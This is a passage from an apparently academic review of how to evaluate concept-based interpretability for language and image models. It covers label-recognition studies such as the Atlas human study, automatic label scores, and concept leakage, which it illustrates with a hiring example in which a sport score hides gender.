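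*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people but a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part. Participants might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. They might also choose the better of two explanations, which is the easiest test to run but comes close to measuring plausibility.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy, such as how few concepts an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation. Without such experiments, a better score on the proxy may not show that an explanation is more useful to people. For example, Poché and colleagues report that one standard method for extracting concepts scored higher on several proxies but produced concepts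 that were less useful for predicting the model's behavior.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend that researchers match the evaluation to the claim. A developer can count terms to show that a model's explanations contain fewer of them, but showing that doctors will make better decisions requires testing doctors, or at least testing people on a closely related task.

### The five conditions from Guide Labs

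The most explicit recent definition for language models comes from Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B. In their August 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues call a model "inherently interpretable" if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the concepts in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation correctly predicts what an intervention will do to the output, within a stated tolerance.
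- *Validity*: the interventions are of a kind that training prepared the model for.
- *Interpretation*: each label accurately describes what its concept representation encodes.
- *Coverage*: the concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the residual.

Agreement has a simple formula. If Δℓ is the change in the logit that researchers observe after an intervention, and Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

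|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. In the earlier example of the fans waiting for a late goal, the explanation predicts that removing the sport vector will lower the logit for "goal" by 2.8. Because that vector acts only on the final multiplication, the logit falls by exactly 2.8 and the error is zero. If a similar intervention in a middle layer lowered the logit by only 2.1, the error would be 0.7, which passes with a tolerance of 1 and fails with a tolerance of 0.5.

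Validity concerns the intervention itself. Researchers can test how much a word mattered by replacing it with a blank symbol. If the model's training included no blanks, its output may change because of the unfamiliar symbol as well as the missing word. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in blanks, so this particular intervention resembles its training inputs.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under *causal faithfulness*, which is whether the explanation correctly describes the model's calculation. Interpretation and coverage make up *semantic faithfulness*, which is whether the labels are accurate and the concepts account for enough. Leakage violates only interpretation, because the numbers can be right even when the label is incomplete.

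Most of the six premises have a counterpart among these conditions, but the last two do not:

| Premise | Guide Labs condition | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Interpretation | People, simplified task |
| Content | Interpretation | Possible without people |
| Use | Nativeness, agreement, validity | Possible without people |
| Coverage | Coverage, with no limit on the number of concepts | People needed to decide how many terms are too many |
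| Prediction | None | People, simplified task |
| Task | None | People, real task |

Of these five properties, only interpretation involves people. Nativeness concerns the model's design, validity concerns its training, agreement compares two numbers, and coverage is a ratio. The paper's proposed test of interpretation is whether people recognise the concepts from the evidence for them, but a person can pass that test without knowing what the model will do next.

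A model could therefore meet all five conditions without helping anybody. For example, a film-review classifier might have 2,000 accurately labelled concepts that contribute equally to the score. The full explanation would be exact and cover 100% of the output, but few people would read it. A summary listing five concepts would cover only 0.25%. The definition also doesn't specify the tolerance or the required coverage, and calling a model inherently interpretable means little without those two numbers.

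Madsen and colleagues present the definition as a guarantee about specific questions, and they say explicitly that it doesn't make the whole model understandable. They want "a human user" to be able to ask which parts of the input mattered, which ideas were responsible for the output, and which training data resembles it. The five conditions help make the answers accurate, but only an experiment with people can show whether people can use them.

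### Is understanding more than prediction?

One objection to making prediction the main test of understanding is that a person can predict something without grasping "how things hang together", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a desire connected with understanding. Somebody who memorised the rule that the film-review classifier rejects reviews mentioning Iran would predict those verdicts correctly with no idea how the rule connects with anything else the classifier does. Strevens holds that understanding why something happens requires grasping a correct explanation of it. Other philosophers think that even a distorted account can provide understanding, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* reports no consensus on which view suits explanations of AI.

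The usual reply is to ask harder questions. The person who memorised the rule about Iran could not answer questions about a review that mentions Iraq, or about what would happen if researchers removed the concept from the hidden state. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) links understanding to the ability to answer such questions, which the philosopher James Woodward describes as questions about what would happen if things had been different. Under the definition in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), a good explanation must enable the person who receives it to answer these questions, and not by luck. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) links prediction and understanding in its title, and reports experiments that tested explanations of image models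 with 1,150 people.

This reply supports the view that people who understand a model better should be able to answer at least some questions about it better, provided the questions go beyond familiar cases. It doesn't prove the stronger view that understanding is only prediction. If people with concept explanations answered none of these questions better than people without them, the developer would have little reason to say that the explanations had improved understanding. A good score is less conclusive, because people may have found a rule of thumb that happens to work. Varying the inputs and including interventions makes that less likely.

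## Whether people recognise a concept from its label

Recognition, the first of the six premises, requires readers to connect a familiar word with the right pattern, so it is harder to satisfy than plain-English labels make it look. Tests of recognition show people a label with evidence for the concept, such as words or passages, and ask whether the two match. The result depends on who wrote the label and where the evidence came from.

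### Who writes the label

People chose the labels for the early concept bottlenecks, but newer systems leave much of the work to language models.

One option is to have a language model write a fixed list of labels in advance. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Language in a Bottle*. They had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class and split them into short phrases, such as "brown head with white stripes" for a sparrow. Human evaluators found the phrases largely understandable and factual. But when given a naive prompt about the flower called bird of paradise, GPT-3 described birds. A reader would understand such a label but learn something false about the flower.

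Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) took the same approach to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They gave ChatGPT four example concepts for each class and asked for more, which produced 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, including "Unappetizing food" and "Lack of humor or wit". A second program scored how similar each training text was to each concept, and the researchers trained the bottleneck to match those scores.

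Researchers label the directions of a sparse autoencoder after training, usually by giving a language model texts that strongly activate each direction. According to Feldhus and Kopf, these labels are often too broad, and changing the prompt can change the label for the same direction.

A label from a fixed list is usually readable, but the model may learn something else under that name. Labels can instead be based on the texts that activate a direction. This starts from what the direction responds to, but the texts may have nothing in common that anyone could name.

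Guide Labs used elements of both approaches to build Atlas, the library of 33,732 concepts behind Steerling-8B. A language model first tagged 44 million passages in its own words, producing nearly 14 million different tags. The company grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would share a cluster, and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't fit together well. Another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, then labelled each remaining cluster in one to six words, based on 50 to 100 of its tags. Finally, the company merged near-duplicates.

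The same Mistral model also judged which clusters were coherent and whether the finished concepts fitted the passages. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a language model might give a fluent name to tags that share words but no meaning, and that a language model checking the name might approve it even though no person would recognise the concept. They therefore tested the labels on people.

### Four ways to score a label

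The simplest test is a *rating*, in which people see a label next to some evidence and say how well the two fit. This is quick but lenient, because people who already have the label will look for whatever matches it.

*Blind naming* is stricter. People see only the evidence and have to write a name themselves, or report that they can't find a concept.

In an *odd-one-out test*, people see several passages, all but one of which activate the concept, and try to pick the one that doesn't belong. With four passages, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The test doesn't need a label, so a concept can pass even if its label is wrong.

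The fourth method replaces people with a language model, called a *simulator*. The simulator reads the label and a new text and predicts how active the concept will be at each token. Researchers then calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. Here is an invented example for a direction that responds to sport:

| | The | fans | waited | for | a | late | goal | Correlation |
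|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | |
| Predicted from "sport" | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "waiting" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −0.35 |

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of them, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Poor labels are only part of the reason, since no short label fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The simulator, the model that predicts a neuron's activity from its label, can also make mistakes. When its predictions are accurate, that may be because it is good at spotting patterns rather than because the label is good.

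A label that is too broad can also score highly on a few texts. If the direction in the example responded only to football, "sport" would still score 0.99 on this sentence, and the mistake would show up only with texts about other sports, such as tennis or swimming. Several newer metrics therefore compare texts that fit the label with texts that don't. One of them, AUROC, is the probability that a random text that fits the label activates the direction more strongly than a random text that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

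Even an accurate label may reveal little about what a model has learned. Feldhus and Kopf list a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so if its directions can be matched with recognisable labels, such labels alone can't show that a trained network has learned the concepts they name.

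### The Atlas study

For their human study, Madsen and colleagues used lists of characteristic words as evidence. They took the passages assigned to a concept and ranked the words in them by *lift*:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

The lift of a word w for a concept c is how common w is in passages with c, divided by how common it is in the whole collection. If "goalkeeper" is 100 times as common in passages about football as in the whole collection, its lift for football is 100. The lift of "the" would be close to 1 for almost any concept. The researchers removed very rare words, which can have a high lift by chance.

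In the first phase, nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts drawn evenly from ten subject areas. They saw the word lists but not Atlas's labels or the original passages. They named each list and rated, from 1 to 5, whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% were ratings of 4 or 5, which the researchers count as recognising a concept. Another 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2, meaning that the words looked like noise. The average rating was 3.52.

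The annotators agreed only moderately with one another. For 53% of the concepts, everyone who rated the list agreed on whether it was coherent. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since many of the concepts came from technical fields that not every annotator would know.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts. Each set of candidates contained the Atlas label, two names that annotators had written in the first phase, and two distractors, which were the labels of related concepts. One distractor came from a nearby branch of the library classification that Guide Labs used to organise Atlas, and the other had a similar meaning according to an embedding model. In a few sets, a deliberately vague filler replaced a missing human name. The annotators saw the candidates in random order, didn't know where each one came from, and never rated names they had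 written themselves.

| Candidate name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas label, written by a language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from a nearby branch | 2.08 | 205 |
| Vague filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Annotators gave Atlas labels a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for human names. For the same concept, the Atlas label had a 0.62 probability of scoring higher than the human name (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). Atlas labels led by 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists and by just over 0.5 points for the others. This supports the view that the language model's labels described something real, because an ability to produce plausible phrases should have helped about as much with noisy lists.

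The comparison with human names doesn't show that language models are better than people at naming concepts. The annotators had only a word list for each concept, while Mistral had dozens of tags that already described the topic. The gap between the Atlas labels and the distractors is stronger evidence, because it shows that people could tell the right label from a related one.

The annotators compared labels with words from passages, and the study didn't use Steerling-8B. Good results therefore show that "football" is a fair name for a group of texts about football, but not that the direction called "football" in the trained model responds to football or makes the model write about it.

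Two further steps separate the label from the model, and both can introduce errors. Guide Labs trained a small annotator model to assign concepts to the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. When Mistral rated these assignments on passages the annotator hadn't seen, their relevance averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is "moderately present". The concepts derived from the original tags had averaged 3.50. Steerling-8B then had to learn from the annotator's assignments, and may have learned some concepts badly.

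Madsen and colleagues check the last step with another automatic score. They take the tokens whose logits a concept's vector raises most and have Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well these tokens represent the label. For the label "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" would count as relevant. They report that this score improves as models are trained with more computing power.

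They also argue that the human study supports using a language model as the judge here, but it does so only in part. The study shows that people can find meaning in lists of words, but the annotators didn't see the trained model's tokens, and the study didn't compare their ratings with Mistral's. A natural next step would be to repeat the second phase with those tokens instead of the characteristic words.

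### Ratings from crowd workers

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing a trained model when they evaluated their text classifiers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first task, workers saw a concept's label with the five texts that activated it most strongly, and rated the match from 1 to 5. These texts show what the trained concept representation responds to when it is most active.

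| Dataset | Concept Bottleneck LLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| News articles (AGnews) | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Average | 4.12 | 2.75 |

It is unclear what the baseline was, because the main text describes a reimplementation of two earlier concept bottlenecks, while the appendix describes randomly selected texts. Beating an earlier system would be much more impressive than beating random texts, which any useful label should do. If the baseline was random, the tie on film reviews is worrying, because workers thought random reviews fitted the labels as well as the most strongly activating ones did.

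The sample was also small and favourable. The researchers tested five concepts per dataset, choosing those with the highest activations, and three workers rated each one. Each score for a single dataset is therefore based on about 15 ratings.

Some labels in the paper's own examples are only nearly right. One film-review concept is labelled "Clever and unexpected humor", but its most strongly activating texts include a complaint about a film that treats "knees in the crotch" as inherently funny. The concept seems to respond to humour in general, so the label is too narrow. An encyclopedia concept is labelled "words related to ship, car, train", which is too broad for the evidence, since all five of its top texts are about ships. A reader who trusted these labels would wrongly predict how the first concept responds to a review that mocks a film's jokes, or perhaps how the second responds to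 an article about trains.

In the second task, workers saw a text, the predicted class and two explanations, each consisting of five concept labels, and said which explanation was better:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Concept Bottleneck LLM clearly better | 27.7% |
| Concept Bottleneck LLM slightly better | 22.3% |
| Equally good | 13.8% |
| Baseline slightly better | 13.8% |
| Baseline clearly better | 14.8% |

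These figures add up to only 92.4%, so either one of them is wrong or some answers are missing. On the published numbers, half the answers favoured the concept bottleneck and about 29% favoured the baseline. The appendix again describes a random baseline, this time with explanations drawn from the same set of concepts.

Sun and colleagues call this task "contribution faithfulness", but it measures the workers' preference. The model calculates each concept's contribution to the predicted class by multiplying its activation by a weight, and the workers saw neither number. They could judge only whether the five labels sounded like good reasons for the prediction, so a list of equally good reasons would have scored just as well even if the model had never used them.

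The test can even penalise an explanation for being faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a customer complains that the price of a haircut has risen from $25 to $32. The model's top five concepts include "Excessive fees", which makes sense, but also "Excessive ads" and "No valet service". Another review praises a circus show, and the top concept is "Engaging podcasts". If these concepts did contribute most, the lists are accurate and useful reports of odd behaviour, but a worker choosing the better explanation would probably prefer something more sensible. Testing whether the concepts really contributed requires changing them and observing the output.

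### Checking the automatic scores against people

Researchers are unlikely to ask people about all 33,732 Atlas concepts, let alone the millions of directions that have been extracted from other models. Automatic scores are an appealing alternative, but they need testing too. Li and colleagues tested them much as psychologists test a questionnaire. A score is *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives similar results, and *valid* if it measures what researchers want it to measure.

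One study sampled 200 concepts from a small language model, Pythia-70M. Half were single neurons and half were directions from a sparse autoencoder. Three people rated each concept's readability from 1 to 5, once for the words that activate it (input) and once for the words it makes more likely (output). The raters ranked the concepts similarly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their average agreement was 0.77 for input and 0.75 for output.

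The researchers then compared five automatic scores with these ratings. Two were based on how often a concept's top words occur together in text, and two compared the words' embeddings. For the fifth, GPT-4 wrote a label and predicted activations from it, as in the simulator method. The GPT-4 score wasn't reliable enough, because it changed when the researchers ran it again. It also cost about a dollar per concept. The scores based on words occurring together varied too much from one batch of text to another.

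The best score was the cosine similarity of the embeddings, averaged over pairs of words:

similarity(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (|e(x)| |e(y)|)

Here e(x) is the embedding of word x, and the score is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The score's correlation with the human ratings was 0.68 for input and 0.75 for output. One direction that responded to "north", "west" and "east" shows why it worked better than the scores based on words occurring together. The embedding score ranked this direction first of the 200, while one of the other scores ranked it 172nd, because a text that mentions north may not mention any other compass direction.

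Li and colleagues recommend the embedding score as a cheap substitute for people in large evaluations, but would keep people for more rigorous ones. However, the score measures whether a concept's words resemble each other, without using a label. The human raters also counted a concept as readable if its words merely shared a grammatical role or could all serve as suffixes. A high score therefore suggests only that a good label could exist. The results also come from very small models, mainly a single layer of Pythia-70M.

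The automatic scores for input and output were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.15. A concept may respond to a clear set of words but make a jumble of other words more likely. Researchers usually base labels on the input side, so a label can accurately describe what activates a concept and still mislead people about how the concept affects the model's output. The GPT-4 score also matched human ratings much better for input, with a correlation of 0.70, than for output, where it was 0.12.

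By 2025, researchers had begun to test a description against both the texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. Feldhus and Kopf describe one such framework, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which also has people judge whether the effect fits the description. Feldhus and Kopf expect such combined tests to become standard, but they find that most automatic scores are still correlational. They call for a shared benchmark in which every feature has an agreed description. Without one, it is hard to say which method produces the most accurate labels, because each study tests different features with different metrics.

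### Training a model to be easy to describe

If a language model can score how easy a concept is to describe, developers can also train a model to get a better score. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a text classifier called ECO-Concept, which learns 20 concepts without labels.

After the classifier has learned its task, GPT-4o reads ten texts that strongly activate each concept, with the activations marked, and summarises the concept in at most ten words. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the summary and other texts, and highlights the words that fit the summary. If the concept is easy to describe, the highlights should match the words the classifier attends to. The researchers measure the difference and train the classifier to reduce it, giving more weight to important concepts.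 If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, the training pushes the concept's activation towards zero. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

Forty-two people completed an odd-one-out test and a set of ratings. On average across seven datasets, they found the odd passage 81% of the time for ECO-Concept and 73% for Cockatiel, the best of three other methods that find concepts without labels. On restaurant reviews, the rates were 77% and 67%, a difference of about six correct answers out of 60. This result is valuable because people, rather than a language model, judged the concepts. ECO-Concept's classifier was also about as accurate as an ordinary one.

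GPT-4o found a clear meaning in only 60 to 85% of the concepts, depending on the dataset. In a separate check, people largely agreed with its summaries, rating them between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5 on average. But this was the lenient kind of test, because they saw each summary next to the texts.

The main risk is that the classifier learns to score well with the judge, which makes a higher score weaker evidence of what it originally measured. Concepts could become easier for GPT-4o to summarise without becoming easier for people to recognise. Pushing a concept towards zero because it has no name also doesn't guarantee that the classifier stops using the underlying pattern, since the information could move into a concept with an acceptable label (leakage). Some of the patterns a classifier relies on may also be real but hard to describe in ten words, and these might be the ones an auditor most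 wants to know about.

The experiments don't settle whether the judge's score made the concepts clearer to people. The researchers compared the classifier with a version that received the same amount of extra training without the score. The score helped, but they made this comparison with automatic metrics, including the share of concepts that a language model considered meaningful. The tests with people compared ECO-Concept only with other methods, which differ from it in many ways. To answer the question, the researchers would have to run the odd-one-out test on both versions of the classifier.

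## Whether a concept carries more than its label says

A person can understand the label "sport" and still misread what the concept does in a model, because the concept also carries other information. This leakage violates the content premise and is different from a wrong label. Anyone who read the top texts for "Clever and unexpected humor" could see that the label was too narrow. With leakage, the top texts fit the label, so reading them doesn't reveal the other information.

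### A sport score that also encodes gender

Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applicants' personal statements and invites everyone whose total score is above zero. One of the model's concepts is a sport score between 0 and 1. A man and a woman describe their football playing in equal detail, but the man's statement gets 0.74 and the woman's gets 0.71. A later layer turns a sport score s into a contribution of 2s, and adds another 2 if s is above 0.725. Both statements contain typing errors, which contribute −2 to each total.

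| Applicant | Sport score | From sport | From typing errors | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.74 | 3.48 | −2.00 | 1.48 | Invite |
| Woman | 0.71 | 1.42 | −2.00 | −0.58 | Reject |

In the explanation of each verdict, the concept contributions add up exactly to the total. The explanation also holds up under intervention. If researchers set the man's sport score to zero, his total falls by 3.48, as predicted. But a person who reads "sport contributed 3.48" will conclude that the model favors an interest in sport and will expect it to invite the woman too, because the explanation doesn't mention gender, which made the difference.

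Leakage is the information a sport score gives about the writer's gender beyond what a true answer to "is this about sport?" would give. If men write about sport more often, even a perfect sport score is some evidence of gender, and that evidence doesn't count as leakage.

In a similar case involving images, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, trained a concept bottleneck to recognise 200 activities in photographs of people. The concepts were mostly objects and places, such as "kettle" and "beach", which the researchers hoped would hide details such as faces. They measured how much better one could guess a person's gender from the model's answers than from those of an equally accurate model that made only random errors. This bias score was 8.19% for the bottleneck and 8.68% for an ordinary network,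 so the concepts had hidden very little. The researchers suspect leakage because most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender, although a few, such as "makeup brush", could reveal it through their ordinary meaning. When they removed the concepts most closely tied to gender and retrained the model, it leaked gender through other concepts.

### Why training produces leakage

Developers often train the concept layer together with the layers after it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains with an example why this encourages leakage. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. It can still separate them by giving cats a slightly higher score for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse.

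In an example with our own numbers, a cat scores 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and a dog scores 0.90 and 0.92. A final layer with weights of 100 and −100 then computes 2 for cats and −2 for dogs. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts these to "cat" probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the model has 88% confidence in the right animal either way. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, lowering one concept score from 0.92 to 0.90 raises the penalty by about 0.02, while replacing a coin toss between cat and dog with 88% confidence in the right animal lowers it by about 0.57. Training therefore favours encoding the animal in small differences between concept scores, especially if the developer gives concept errors a low weight.

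Havasi and colleagues varied this weight in models that identify bird species from photographs. They counted a photograph's concepts as right only if the model got all 112 right.

| Concept scores | Weight on concept errors | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Graded | 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Graded | 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes or no | Trained separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |

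With the lowest weight, the model got all 112 concepts right only 0.1% of the time, but it still identified 82% of the birds. This measure is strict, since one mistake counts as a failure, so the low figure doesn't mean that the scores were meaningless. Replacing the predicted scores with the true values gives stronger evidence. This should help, but the jointly trained models still misidentified birds even with every true value, because a plain 0 or 1 erases the decimals that the final layer had learned to use.

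Concepts can carry extra information even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained the concept layer first, without reference to the final task, and then froze it. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts was always no. A model that relied only on those answers would have had to guess, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

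This happens because a graded score measures how closely an image resembles a 4, and some digits look more like a 4 than others do. The scores therefore preserve part of the layout of the data, which the next network can use. A person who saw the 69% might conclude that being a 4 or a 5 helped the model recognise odd numbers, even though the data set contains no 4s or 5s.

### Graded scores and yes-or-no answers

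*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) uses another bird example to show the difference between a yes-or-no answer and a graded concept. A person who sees a bird with a blue breast answers no when asked whether its breast is gray. A graded concept might give 0.2 instead of 0 because the breast is blue or the head is gray, and that difference is a hint about the species.

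Rounding removes such hints. In the hiring example, 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1, so the two applicants get the same verdict. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with graded scores but fell to chance, about 50%, when the scores were rounded. In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reported that the yes-or-no concepts in its image models didn't leak either.

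Many yes-or-no answers together can still convey a lot. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the digit concepts with meaningless ones that each split the images at random into two groups. With 100 of these, a network could tell odd from even 78% of the time from yes-or-no values and 92% of the time from graded scores. The 78% isn't leakage in the strict sense, because each answer conveyed only which group the image was in. But it shows that an accurate model can have concepts that are irrelevant to its task.

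Rounding used to reduce accuracy more than it does now. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, yes-or-no concepts lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on three sets of photographs. A version that also learned which concepts tend to occur together was more accurate than the graded model on all three.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

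I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the right answer in the data, c the true concept values, ĉ the model's concept scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the employer's past decisions favoured men in the way our model does, and take only applicants who wrote about sport and made typing errors, half of them men. Knowing the true concepts leaves the decision a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the model's scores settles it, which leaves 0 bits, so the leakage is 1 bit.

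Researchers train one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then compare their errors. Makonnen and colleagues tested this mainly on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage, and the estimates generally fell as leakage decreased. Some estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be. The estimates also depend on the classifiers, and weak ones could miss information that the model's own later layers use.

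Other measures compare concepts individually. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept labelled "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Its measure starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer and checks whether their predicted values predict the answer better than the true values do. It then adds the other concepts one at a time, repeats the comparison, and averages the differences.

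*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. A low score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the output. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer directly from the image, so information doesn't have to pass through its concepts.

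These measurements come from images and artificial data, and evidence for text is much thinner. There are good reasons to expect leakage in text models too. The Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models of Sun and colleagues use graded scores, for instance. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, represent each concept by a score and an embedding. One of their classifiers, which they tested on material such as drug reviews, computes

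output = w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + b

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are concept scores. This looks like a simple weighted sum, but the model calculates new weights for every text from the concept embeddings. Even if "sport" were exactly 1 for both of our applicants, its weight could be 0.9 for the man and 0.4 for the woman. The researchers measured accuracy and the effects of changing concepts, but none of the metrics they list would detect this.

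Text makes it easier to check whether a concept carries more than its label says. Researchers can change a name or a pronoun in an applicant's statement, keep what it says about football the same, and see whether the sport score or its weight changes.

### Remedies and their costs

Training the concept layer separately removes the training pressure to encode the answer, but the digit experiment shows that graded scores can still leak information about it. A stricter remedy is to train the final layers on the true concept values. Those layers are never trained on scores such as 0.71 and 0.74, so they can't learn to tell them apart. This requires true values for every training example, and it can lower accuracy a lot. In the bird experiments by Havasi and colleagues, such a model correctly identified 72.8% of the birds, about ten percentage points below the best jointly trained model.

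Leakage often happens because the concept set leaves out something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues show this with an artificial task where the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are present. A model given only two of the concepts can determine the answer when they agree and has to guess when they don't, so it should be right 75% of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with graded scores for two concepts was right more than 90% of the time, because both scores also carried information about the third.

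One response is to add a *side channel*, an unlabelled part of the concept layer for whatever the labels don't cover. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to this model, it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the labelled scores still leaked. Havasi and colleagues had more success using yes-or-no values for both the concepts and the side channel. Their side channel recovered the accuracy lost to the missing concepts, and correcting the labelled concepts still improved the predictions, but its content remains unexplained. Their full design, which also predicts the concepts one after another, took about 17 times as long to train as a plain yes-or-no model on hospital data, and a little over twice as long on bird data.

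A side channel can also duplicate what the labelled concepts carry, so developers may add a penalty on dependence between the two. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier generative models whose training pushes the unlabelled embeddings to be orthogonal to the labelled ones. Steerling-8B also has labelled and unlabelled channels. Orthogonal vectors have a dot product of zero, but they can still carry the same information. For example, the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) are orthogonal for every value of s, yet both contain s.

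Penalising correlation between the values would catch this case, but it would miss nonlinear dependence. Suppose a labelled channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an unlabelled channel always holds the square of that value:

| Labelled channel | Unlabelled channel | Product |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products average zero, and so does the labelled channel, so the correlation is exactly zero. But the labelled value determines the unlabelled one, so a later layer that can compute a square can recover the unlabelled value. Mahinpei and colleagues found this kind of problem in concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between concepts. They could still predict each of three concepts about digits from any part of the concept layer. When concepts are independent, they recommend penalising *mutual information*, which covers every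 kind of dependence. However, mutual information is much harder to estimate than correlation, and the penalty would be wrong for concepts that naturally occur together, such as "goalkeeper" and "football".

Developers can target hidden content directly if they know which content worries them. Tong and colleagues trained a second network to guess gender from the classifier's output, while training the classifier to prevent it from succeeding. This training, combined with a filter that kept only the strongest concepts in each image, reduced bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy. The method requires gender labels, and it does not protect against leaks nobody thought to look for.

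### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. On a bird task with only 22 of the 112 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. One with 500 additional unlabelled values was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well.

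Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the additional content supplies what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage this, training also penalises the errors that the model makes when it receives the true concept values. The resulting model used its concepts much as the non-leaky one did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the non-leaky model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the additional penalty.

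This is a good argument against banning unlabelled content, but it doesn't justify the sport score in the hiring example, where the explanation attributes the hidden content to sport. If a model has 500 openly unlabelled values, its explanation can include how much they contributed, and a person can see that the explanation is partial. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model to learn unfair shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks and sets it aside. The evidence also comes from accuracy, interventions and weights, so it doesn't show how people would interpret the explanations.

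Espinosa Zarlenga asks critics to name a criterion that could prove them wrong, and people's predictions of a model's verdicts provide one. Researchers could show people a model's past verdicts with concept explanations, then ask them to predict its verdicts on pairs of new texts. Some pairs would match in both the labelled concepts and the suspected hidden content, while others would differ only in the hidden content, as our two applicants do. A second group would do the same without the explanations.

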